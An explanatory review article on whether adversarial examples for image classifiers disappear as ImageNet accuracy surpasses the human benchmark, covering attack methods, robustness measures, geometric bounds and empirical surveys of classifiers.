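# Do adversarial examples disappear as classifiers reach human-level accuracy on natural images?

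## What adversarial examples, accuracy and human level mean here

Image classification is the task of choosing, from a fixed list, the name of what a photograph shows. A modern classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each name on the list. The name with the highest score is the classifier's answer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, by adjusting them until the answers fit a large set of photographs that people have labelled.

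An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it, although the correct label is the same. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network recognises a panda but gives a different answer for a second picture that looks identical to a person. Researchers first described adversarial examples in 2013. Classifiers have become far more accurate since then, and on the best-known benchmark their error rate has fallen below the figure the field uses for people. Whether the extra accuracy also eliminates adversarial examples depends a good deal on how researchers measure accuracy, attacks and human performance.

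### ImageNet and its scores

The benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled images as of 2014. An annual competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, used a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, and in discussions of classifiers "ImageNet" usually means that subset. Each photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows several things. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. Nothing in the image indicates which one the label names, so the organisers allowed five guesses. Top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matches the label, and top-1 error counts only the first guess.

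*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning top-5 errors: 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 (AlexNet, the large neural network that turned the field towards such methods), 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. Papers now report top-1 accuracy most often. It measures agreement with the labels, which can be wrong. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images needed more than one label.

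### The discovery

AlexNet was a year old when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that they could make such networks fail at will. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

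Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. The exact problem is hard to solve, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical optimiser. This search found adversarial examples for every sample on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. In one set of pictures, AlexNet classified every altered image as an ostrich, whatever it showed. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

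The same altered images often fooled other networks, which suggests the problem was not peculiar to one network. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Alterations computed against a network from one half, and scaled up to an average size of 0.1, fooled a network from the other half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. At their original size of about 0.06, the alterations fooled it only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise. The direction of a change also mattered far more than its size. Random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while the small tailored changes reduced it to zero.

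Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. Training works by computing a gradient, which tells the programmer how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. An attacker can hold the weights still and compute the same thing for the pixels. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

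η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where η is the change, J the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. With ε equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, this was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 challenge, on a photograph of a panda. The network's new answer was "gibbon", and later surveys such as *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprint the picture.

One explanation for adversarial examples is that many small changes add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies its n inputs by weights of average size m and sums the results. If each input moves up or down by ε to match the sign of its weight, the sum shifts by εmn. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the shift grows with the number of pixels, so invisible changes across a large image can shift the sum a lot. The attack works on real networks, but it is doubtful how well this explanation describes them.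 *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between a photograph and its altered version, and found that the network was less linear along the attack direction than along random ones.

### Measuring an attack

The perturbation is the change that an attacker adds to the image, one number for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so its perturbation does too. Researchers mostly use two measures of a perturbation's size. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget, which papers write as ε, is the largest size that an attack's perturbation may have on the chosen measure.

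Take a budget of 4/255 in L-infinity size. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value by up to four steps, about 1.6% of the range. (Attack programs also clip the result, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, so that no value leaves the range.) If all 150,528 values move by the full amount, the L2 size on a 0 to 1 scale is

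(4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 0.0157 × 388 ≈ 6.1

and no change within this L-infinity budget can have a larger one. The reverse does not hold. An attacker with an L2 budget of 6.1 could instead turn 37 values all the way from 0 to 1, roughly a dozen pixels from black to white, and leave the rest of the picture alone. A classifier that resists every change within 4/255 may have no defence against that. A figure for robustness therefore means little until one knows both the measure and the budget. Raising the budget helps the attacker but has a cost, since, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) puts it, larger values of ε also make the change easier for a person to detect.

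Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attack within a stated budget. On RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built to resist attacks, one mid-table entry from 2020 has a clean accuracy of 88.25% and a robust accuracy of 60.04%. These figures are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Out of every 100 test images, the classifier gets about 12 wrong without an attack, another 28 wrong when attacked, and 60 right even under attack.

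Robustness can also be measured by the smallest successful perturbation, which is the least change that makes a given classifier err on a given image. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. Szegedy and colleagues reported similar measurements for digits, in which a less accurate classifier was harder to fool. Making a linear classifier with 20% test error misclassify every training image took an average distortion of 0.14, while a network with 1.54% test error took only 0.065. I would not put much weight on this comparison.

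The model with 20% error was trained with an extreme penalty on large weights, which alone makes a classifier less sensitive. Among the other models, higher error did not always go with a larger distortion. Fooling one with 1.9% error took a distortion of 0.086, more than the 0.062 needed for a linear model with 7.4% error.

Finding the true smallest change is rarely feasible, so in practice both measures depend on the quality of the attack. The one-step method is quick but weak. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), it produced a top-1 error of around 63–69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32, so increasing the budget sixteenfold helped the attacker very little. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the image back to the boundary if it has gone outside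 the budget. *Soft Adversarial Training Can Retain Natural Accuracy* (2022) attributes PGD's greater strength over one-step attacks to this repetition. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed, based on experiments, that a network that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.

That was a hypothesis, and some defences only make the gradient useless to the attacker. A different attack may succeed on an image where PGD fails, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the real one. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack to address this. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD, FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

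These are mostly white-box attacks, which the attacker computes with full access to the target model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on other models and then tries it on the target, as in the experiment with the two halves of MNIST. An undefended classifier is trained only for accuracy. Adversarial training keeps making new attacks on the training images as the network learns, and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of this on digits, the error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

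### Where "human level" came from

The human top-5 error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed each test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example photographs per class, and asked the annotator to choose five classes. A second annotator, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, did much worse.

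| Labeller or system | Test images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1,500 | 5.1% |
| Second annotator | 258 | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | the first annotator's 1,500 | 6.8% |
| Six networks combined (He and colleagues, 2015) | 100,000 | 4.94% |

Within months, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94% from six networks combined and described it as the first result to surpass human-level performance on the task. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* gives the credit to ResNet, later the same year.) The margin was 0.16 percentage points, but the human figure came from a sample of 1,500 images and has a sampling uncertainty of about 1.1 points either way. The 2015 result was therefore effectively a tie with one well-practised labeller, and the paper's best single network, at 5.71%, was still behind. The later winners, at 3.57% and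 2.25%, are clearly ahead of that labeller, but the comparison was still with one person, and other researchers trained a larger group only later.

The comparison also tested knowledge that most people have no reason to acquire, such as how to tell apart the more than 120 breeds of dog in the dataset. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the first annotator's errors to fine distinctions like these. Another 24% happened because the annotator did not think of the right class as an option. About 21% of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, a type of mistake the annotator never made, and 13% involved photographs with colour or contrast filters. Two labellers with similar numbers of errors can evidently fail on quite different pictures. He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

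The comparison included no images altered to cause mistakes. "Human level" in this sense refers to top-5 error on unaltered photographs from 1,000 categories, which doesn't measure the robustness of either the networks or the annotator.

### The dispute

One side expects attacks to fade as errors become rare. An adversarial example is an error, so a classifier that made no errors on any image would have none. Szegedy and colleagues had similarly expected a network that does well on new photographs to be unaffected by changes too small to alter the object, and they asked how a network that generalises well could be confused by images that look just like ordinary ones. If early networks failed because they had learned only part of what distinguishes a panda from other things, then networks that learn the rest should be harder to fool, and eventually an attacker would have to change the animal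 itself.

The other side holds that average accuracy and worst-case behaviour are different quantities. Test accuracy is an average over ordinary photographs, whereas an attack searches for the worst image in the neighbourhood of each photograph. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 150,528 values in an image has up to nine possible settings, and the number of possible images runs to more than 143,000 digits. Errors could be so rare among these images that no test set would ever contain one, yet there could still be one close to every photograph. Szegedy and colleagues offered this as a possible answer to their own question, comparing the errors to the rational numbers, which have zero total length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point. They also said they did not know how common such images were. Goodfellow and colleagues added that the standard training objective does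 not include resistance to attacks, so there is no particular reason to expect it as a by-product.

### Three things "disappear" could mean

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as adversarial examples disappearing. There are at least three possibilities:

1. No change within a fixed small budget fools the classifier.
2. The smallest successful change becomes large enough for people to notice.
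3. Whatever fools the classifier also fools people.

The fixed-budget version is the easiest to test, because it only requires robust accuracy to equal clean accuracy at a chosen ε. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify which ε matters, and a classifier could pass at 1/255 but fail almost completely at 8/255.

A threshold based on whether people would notice the change is less arbitrary, but it depends on human eyesight as well as the classifier. Neither L2 nor L-infinity size measures how noticeable a change is. For example, faint grain over a whole photograph and a dozen white dots on a dark background can have the same L2 size but look very different. People can also notice a change without being misled by it. In one of their digit experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues changed pixel values by a quarter of the full range, which is plainly visible. People can still read such digits easily,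 but the network got 89.4% of them wrong.

The version about shared mistakes sets no limit on the size of the change. A tiny change may still fool the classifier, as long as it also fools people. If an attack alters a picture so much that people no longer see the labelled object, the result is an invalid adversarial image, because the original label no longer fits and the classifier is not wrong to give a new one. There is some evidence that attacks on existing networks already push images slightly in this direction. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations from several networks and obtained shapes that people could recognise, in one case a frog, though it does not rule out that other factors contribute to the networks' errors. Testing the shared-mistakes version properly requires showing altered images to people as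 well as machines, and the version assumes that human mistakes are the right ones for a classifier to make.

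## Mathematical arguments about error rate and distance to the nearest mistake

Rare errors can lie close to almost every image because of the geometry of high-dimensional space. Intuition from three dimensions is a poor guide to this geometry because an image has thousands.

Suppose a classifier labels points on the surface of a ball of radius 1 and mislabels every point in a round cap at the north pole that covers 1% of the surface. In three dimensions, the cap extends only 0.02 down from the pole, and a point on the equator is about 1.27 in a straight line from the nearest error. In 500 dimensions, a point has 500 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly all of the surface lies in a thin band around the equator, and a cap that covers 1% of it must extend down to a height of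 about 0.10. A typical point is then only about 0.10 from an error. In the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet input, this distance is 0.006.

No other error region of the same area is farther away, on average, than the cap. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a type of theorem that relates the size of a region to the size of its surroundings.

### The two-spheres experiment

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, tested whether trained networks behave this way. Half the data points came from a sphere of radius 1 in 500-dimensional space and half from a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the network had to tell which sphere each point came from. Measuring a point's distance from the centre solves the task perfectly.

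A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. A modified PGD attack still found errors. The attack rescales the point to its original length after every step, so the point stays on its own sphere and its correct label cannot change. The errors were an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

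Their theorem limits the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. If the classifier gets a share μ of that sphere wrong, with μ no more than one half, the limit is roughly

average distance ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ is the normal distribution function, so that Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z. (The theorem fixes the limit only up to a constant factor, and this is the approximation they compared with real networks.) The derivation follows the cap argument: the cap is the best case, and each coordinate of a random point is close to normal with standard deviation 1/√n. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10 and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore little more than doubles the distance.

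Gilmer and colleagues tested this limit on 60 trained networks, using three designs, five sizes of training set and four random starts for each combination. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters did about as well as a much simpler one. So on this task, only a lower error rate could make the average distance to an error much larger.

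That supports the view that attacks fade as errors become rare, but it also suggests they would fade extremely slowly. With an unlimited supply of training points, one of the three designs reached zero error and had no adversarial examples. This network squares its hidden values, which makes its boundary an ellipsoid with 500 axes, and the ellipsoid's formula shows whether any errors exist. Each axis has a coefficient, and the network makes no errors only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

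When trained on only a million points, the same design again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were out of range. (The paper's text gives 325 of 500, with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.) A random point's length is spread over all the axes, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can prevent this by shifting the point towards the axis with the worst coefficient. Gilmer and colleagues also started a network at a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again, because the training objective rewards confident answers on average and does not directly measure the number of mistakes.

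A classifier can solve this task without the networks' fragility. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructed a robust classifier for the two spheres by linking points within a certain distance of each other, which joins the points on the inner sphere into one large group and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated. The fragility also depended on dimension, since the attack found no errors when Gilmer and colleagues repeated their first experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions.

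### From errors under noise to distance

Noisy copies of a photograph lie close to a sphere around it, although photographs themselves do not lie on a sphere. If the noise adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation s to each of the image's n values, nearly all the copies are at a distance of about s√n from the original. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this fact in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to predict how close the nearest adversarial example should be.

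Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the image and lies at an L2 distance d. Let w be the direction that points straight at it, scaled to length 1. A noisy copy is wrong if the noise moves it more than d in the direction w. The movement in that direction is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers whose squared weights add up to 1, so it is itself normal with standard deviation s, however many values the image has. The error rate m among noisy copies is therefore

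m = Φ(−d/s)

and solving for d gives

d = −s · Φ⁻¹(m)

With s = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the results are as follows.

| Error rate under noise (m) | Φ⁻¹(m) | Distance to the boundary (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.01% | −3.72 | 0.37 |
| One in a billion | −6.00 | 0.60 |

An ImageNet-sized image has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. At an error rate of 1%, the nearest mistake is about 0.23 from the original image, and a typical noisy copy is about 170 times as far away. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.23 evenly over the whole image, each value changes by 0.0006, or about 0.15 of a brightness step.

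Cutting the error rate ten-million-fold, from 1% to one in a billion, multiplies the distance to the nearest mistake by only about 2.6. The tail of a normal distribution shrinks so fast that each further gain in distance requires cutting errors by a much larger factor than the last. The longest change that a budget of 4/255 allows has length 6.1. With a flat boundary and s = 0.1, keeping the nearest mistake that far away would require an error rate under noise below one in 10⁸⁰⁰.

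Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the formula's prediction. In one ImageNet example, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle at s = 0.08. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the boundary, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189. In a CIFAR-10 example, the paper gives a predicted distance of 0.081 and reports an error at 0.159, but its stated noise error rate of 0.21% would give a prediction of 0.115.

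The formula estimates the general scale of distances to errors better than it estimates the distance to the nearest error for a particular image. An attack that could choose any wrong label got the same panda image classified as an "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, about 38% of the noisy copies would be classified as indris. Unless that many were, the boundary must be curved there.

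The adversarially trained network departed most from the formula among the CIFAR-10 networks, with errors further away than predicted. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits departed even more, resisting small attacks better but doing no better under noise. A classifier can evidently gain robustness by bending its boundary, and the slow growth in the table does not hold for every network.

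One version holds for any boundary, but it applies to the noisy copies of a photograph, not to the photograph itself. If noise causes errors at a rate m below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −s · Φ⁻¹(m), and a flat boundary achieves this maximum. Ford and colleagues found that five networks were already close to this maximum. For noisy images, the only way to increase this distance much further is therefore to make fewer errors under noise.

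### Why clean accuracy does not settle the distance

In these formulas, m is the share of noisy copies of one image that the classifier gets wrong. An ImageNet score measures accuracy on unaltered photographs, and the derivation does not relate that accuracy to m. A network could label every test photograph correctly and still misclassify 1% of the noisy copies of each. With s = 0.1 and flat boundaries, every photograph would then have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.23.

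In practice, a network can be much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, even after training on noise. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained by Ford and colleagues had 95% accuracy on clean images. When they trained the same kind of network on images with noise of scale 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images, an error rate of 22.5%.

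Human-level clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the distance to the nearest mistake unless errors under noise fall along with clean errors. That may happen to some extent, but it has to be measured. Even if a network also matched people on noisy photographs, with an error rate of 0.01% at s = 0.1, a flat boundary would be only 0.37 away.

However, errors on noisy images are a useful check on claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested a set of published ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had since broken, and none had improved accuracy on noisy images.

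### What the general theorems assume about photographs

Other researchers looked for limits that apply to all classifiers. Such limits depend on assumptions about the images, because it is easy to invent data that a classifier can label robustly.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces the images. It takes a list of k independent normal random numbers and turns them into a picture. In the simplest case, smoothness means that moving the list by a distance t moves the picture by at most L·t. If the classifier gives no single answer to more than half of the images, the share of images within a distance η of a different answer is at least

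1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L this is 83%. On the paper's scale, a typical image has length about √k, so if k is large and L is small in comparison, a relatively small change can alter the classifier's answer for most images.

The formula contains no error rate, so it applies even to a classifier that is never wrong on unaltered images, and it would apply to human vision as well. Fawzi and colleagues therefore argued that either small changes can alter what people see in such images, or the theorem's assumption of a smooth generator with very many input variables is not a good model of photographs.

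With a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and k = 100, the theorem implies that a change of at most 10% of the image's length can alter any classifier's answer for a quarter of the images. The corresponding change was 0.02% for an undefended network with a 3.9% error rate and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. Even if the assumption is right, it explains very little of these networks' fragility.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did without a generator and assumed that images of each class are not too crowded together. Let U be the density of a class at its most crowded spot, relative to an even spread over all possible settings of the pixels. For a class whose label the classifier gives to no more than half of those settings, a random image is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with probability at least

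1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

When U is close to 1, a distance of ε = 1 is enough for more than 99.9% of images. That is tiny compared with the distance of 388 between an all-black and an all-white ImageNet image.

Photographs are far from evenly spread over the possible images, since almost every random setting of the pixels looks like static. Even slight structure can be enough to make the theorem uninformative. If each of the 150,528 values in a class's images were random within 99.5% of its range, U would be about 10³²⁷. At ε = 10, the other factor in the formula is about 10⁻²⁷⁵, so the product is far above 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Adversarial examples may still exist in such a class, but this argument does not prove that they do.

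If photographs lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all images, as many researchers suppose, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggested thickening the surface by adding slight noise to every pixel, so that the theorem applies to the noisy images. Their bound is also weak for L-infinity budgets, where the same formula holds but interesting values of ε are far below 1. They found that some sets of images come close to the bound, so its weakness is not just the result of a loose proof.

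High resolution alone does not explain adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. The smallest change that defeats every possible classifier grows in proportion to the length of the image, so the larger digits are no easier to attack in principle. Ordinary training still produced more fragile networks on the larger digits. CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with almost the same number of pixel values, with or without adversarial training, and the researchers attribute this at least partly to the photographs' greater variety. They conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the limit depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

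*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) also tried to estimate the limit on robustness from real images. It searched datasets for a region that contains a given share of the images and has as few others as possible within the attack budget. The region represents a hypothetical classifier's errors, so the fewer images near it, the more robust a classifier with that error rate could be. In most settings, the best trained networks were far less robust than the estimated limit.

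Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the search by using regions with flat boundaries. This raised the estimate of achievable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 from about 82% to above 93%. The 2020 RobustBench entry described earlier had 60.04% at the same budget. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration, the tendency of small regions to lie close to nearly everything, is not the main cause of fragility on these benchmarks. Gilmer and colleagues had seen a similar gap on handwritten digits. A hypothetical error region holding 1% of the images could be 6.59 away on average, while the errors of a trained network with 0.7% error were 1.3 away on average.

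These searches show where errors could be, but training a classifier to make its errors there is harder. Real errors also tend to fall on ambiguous images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore considered only regions where people's labels are sufficiently uncertain. This restriction can lower the estimated limit on robustness but never raise it.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that the sphere theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real images may have more structure than a sphere. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the geometry to the network instead of the images. It uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that adversarial examples exist for various convolutional networks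 with random weights. The proof does not require a model of photographs, but the networks it covers are untrained and so have no meaningful accuracy.

### A task where the most accurate classifier is fragile

In the two-spheres task, lower error comes with greater robustness, but in some other tasks the two conflict. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gave an early result of this kind. It found that on difficult tasks, any linear or quadratic classifier with a low error rate is vulnerable.

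Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple example that applies to every type of classifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each remaining feature is a normal random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so any one of these features alone barely helps predict the label.

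The average of 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, and the same rule is right only about 0.1% of the time. The attack barely changes the first feature, which is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

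No classifier can combine the advantages of both. Out of 100 examples, about 5 have a misleading first feature. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most one error in 100, so it must get at least 4 of these 5 right, which requires following the weak features instead of the first one. The attack makes the other 95 examples look like those 5, so the classifier also follows the weak features on at least four-fifths of them and gets at most 19 right. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy of 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, which is 76% at 96% clean accuracy, 19% at 99%, and zero at 100%.

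More training data would not help, since even a classifier built from the exact probabilities has this problem. In this task, rising accuracy makes attacks more effective. The distribution is made up, though, and the argument depends on the reliable feature sometimes being wrong.

One objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust on photographs. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, the last few points of accuracy, including those that take a network past the human score, could come from features that an attacker can manipulate. Later experiments tested whether photographs contain such predictive but brittle features.

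### How far apart the image classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images lack the overlap on which the example depends. They measured the L-infinity distance between the closest images with different labels in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

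| Dataset | Closest test and training images | Closest pair within the training set | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual budget, leaving aside a handful of very noisy images and duplicates in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

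If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a simple rule that assigns each picture to the class containing the closest image is both accurate and robust, at least in theory. A picture changed by less than r remains within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the rule still classifies it correctly. Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on such data. This conclusion does not apply to the toy distribution, whose classes overlap because the first feature is sometimes wrong and normal random numbers have no upper or lower limit. The theorem about that distribution also requires an attack large enough to reverse the averages of the weak features, whereas real attack budgets are much smaller than the distances in the table.

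The argument is valid, but the measurements support it less strongly than they might appear to. L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of thousands of values, even if both show dogs. Large gaps between classes are therefore expected, and they do not make a new photograph easier to classify. The rule in the proof also requires every image that each class could contain, so the guarantee does not carry over to a rule that uses only a finite training set.

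The distances were also measured on samples, so a larger sample could contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this but pointed out that such pairs must be rare if none appeared in the test sets. The full ImageNet benchmark is a harder case than the subset they measured, because many of its photographs need more than one label and the assumption of separate classes fails for those.

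A robust and accurate classifier may well exist for these datasets, but ordinary training did not produce one. Yang and colleagues trained an undefended CIFAR-10 network that had a clean accuracy of 93.81% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under PGD at the budget in the table. They blamed the training methods, because ordinary training lets a network's scores change too abruptly around each image, and the methods that smooth the scores do much better on the training images than on new ones.

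## Surveys of ImageNet classifiers by accuracy and smallest successful attack

Many trained ImageNet classifiers are public, and their top-1 accuracies run from about 40% to about 90%. Researchers can run the same attack on many of them and check whether fooling the more accurate ones requires larger changes to the image. These surveys use real photographs, so they don't need the theorems' assumptions about the data, but their results depend on the quality of the attack.

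### Two early surveys with opposite results

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, compared eight networks with top-1 error rates from 43.2% for AlexNet down to 25.1% for ResNet-152. They used 10,000 photographs from the training set, ten per class, that all eight networks classified correctly. Each of their three attacks computed one direction from the gradient and moved the image along it until the label changed. The first used the sign of the gradient, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done, the second used the gradient itself, and the third lowered the score of the correct class while raising that of the class with the closest score.

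The more accurate networks generally needed larger changes. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the largest change to any pixel value was 1 brightness step for VGG-16, 3 for a version of GoogLeNet, 5 for ResNet-50 and 9 for ResNet-152. Rozsa and colleagues suggested that better networks separate the classes more widely, which would improve both accuracy and robustness. Accuracy cannot fully explain even the shark results, since VGG-16 and that version of GoogLeNet have almost the same error rate (31.6% and 31.1%).

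Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing 18 networks with accuracies between 41.5% and 82.7%. They attacked 1,000 validation photographs, leaving out those a network already got wrong. They measured L-infinity size with an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps, and L2 size with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a slow optimiser that looks for the smallest change. In their main results, the attack had to produce a specific wrong label chosen at random.

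AlexNet, the second least accurate of the 18, needed the largest changes. From six of the networks, Su and colleagues derived a formula for the average smallest change on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

smallest L-infinity change ≈ 0.029 · ln(top-1 error) + 0.062

The smallest change that fools AlexNet is 0.038, or 9.6 brightness steps. For NASNet, the most accurate network, it is 0.011, or 2.8 steps. Each halving of the error rate reduces the change by 0.02.

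The slope of this line is weak evidence that accuracy costs robustness. Su and colleagues fitted it only to networks on the "Pareto frontier", those that no other network in the survey beat on both accuracy and robustness. Among such networks, a more accurate one is always less robust, so the line has to slope downwards. AlexNet's position is better evidence, but MobileNet-0.50-160, which has similar accuracy (59.1%, against AlexNet's 56.9%), was among the most fragile of the 18 networks. The formula also reaches zero at an accuracy of 88.2%, which later networks have passed.

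Su and colleagues found that a network's design affected its robustness more than its size did. Within three families of networks, including the ResNets, deeper versions took slightly larger L-infinity changes to fool. The deeper ResNets were also more accurate, so the two surveys agree on this point.

Differences in method could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Rozsa and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. A random target label is usually harder to reach, and the distance to it can shrink while the distance to the nearest wrong label grows. A straight-line search also overestimates the smallest successful change wherever the decision boundary curves, so if more accurate networks have more curved boundaries, the 2016 survey made them look more robust than they were. Its photographs also came from the training set, which the more accurate networks may have fitted more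 closely.

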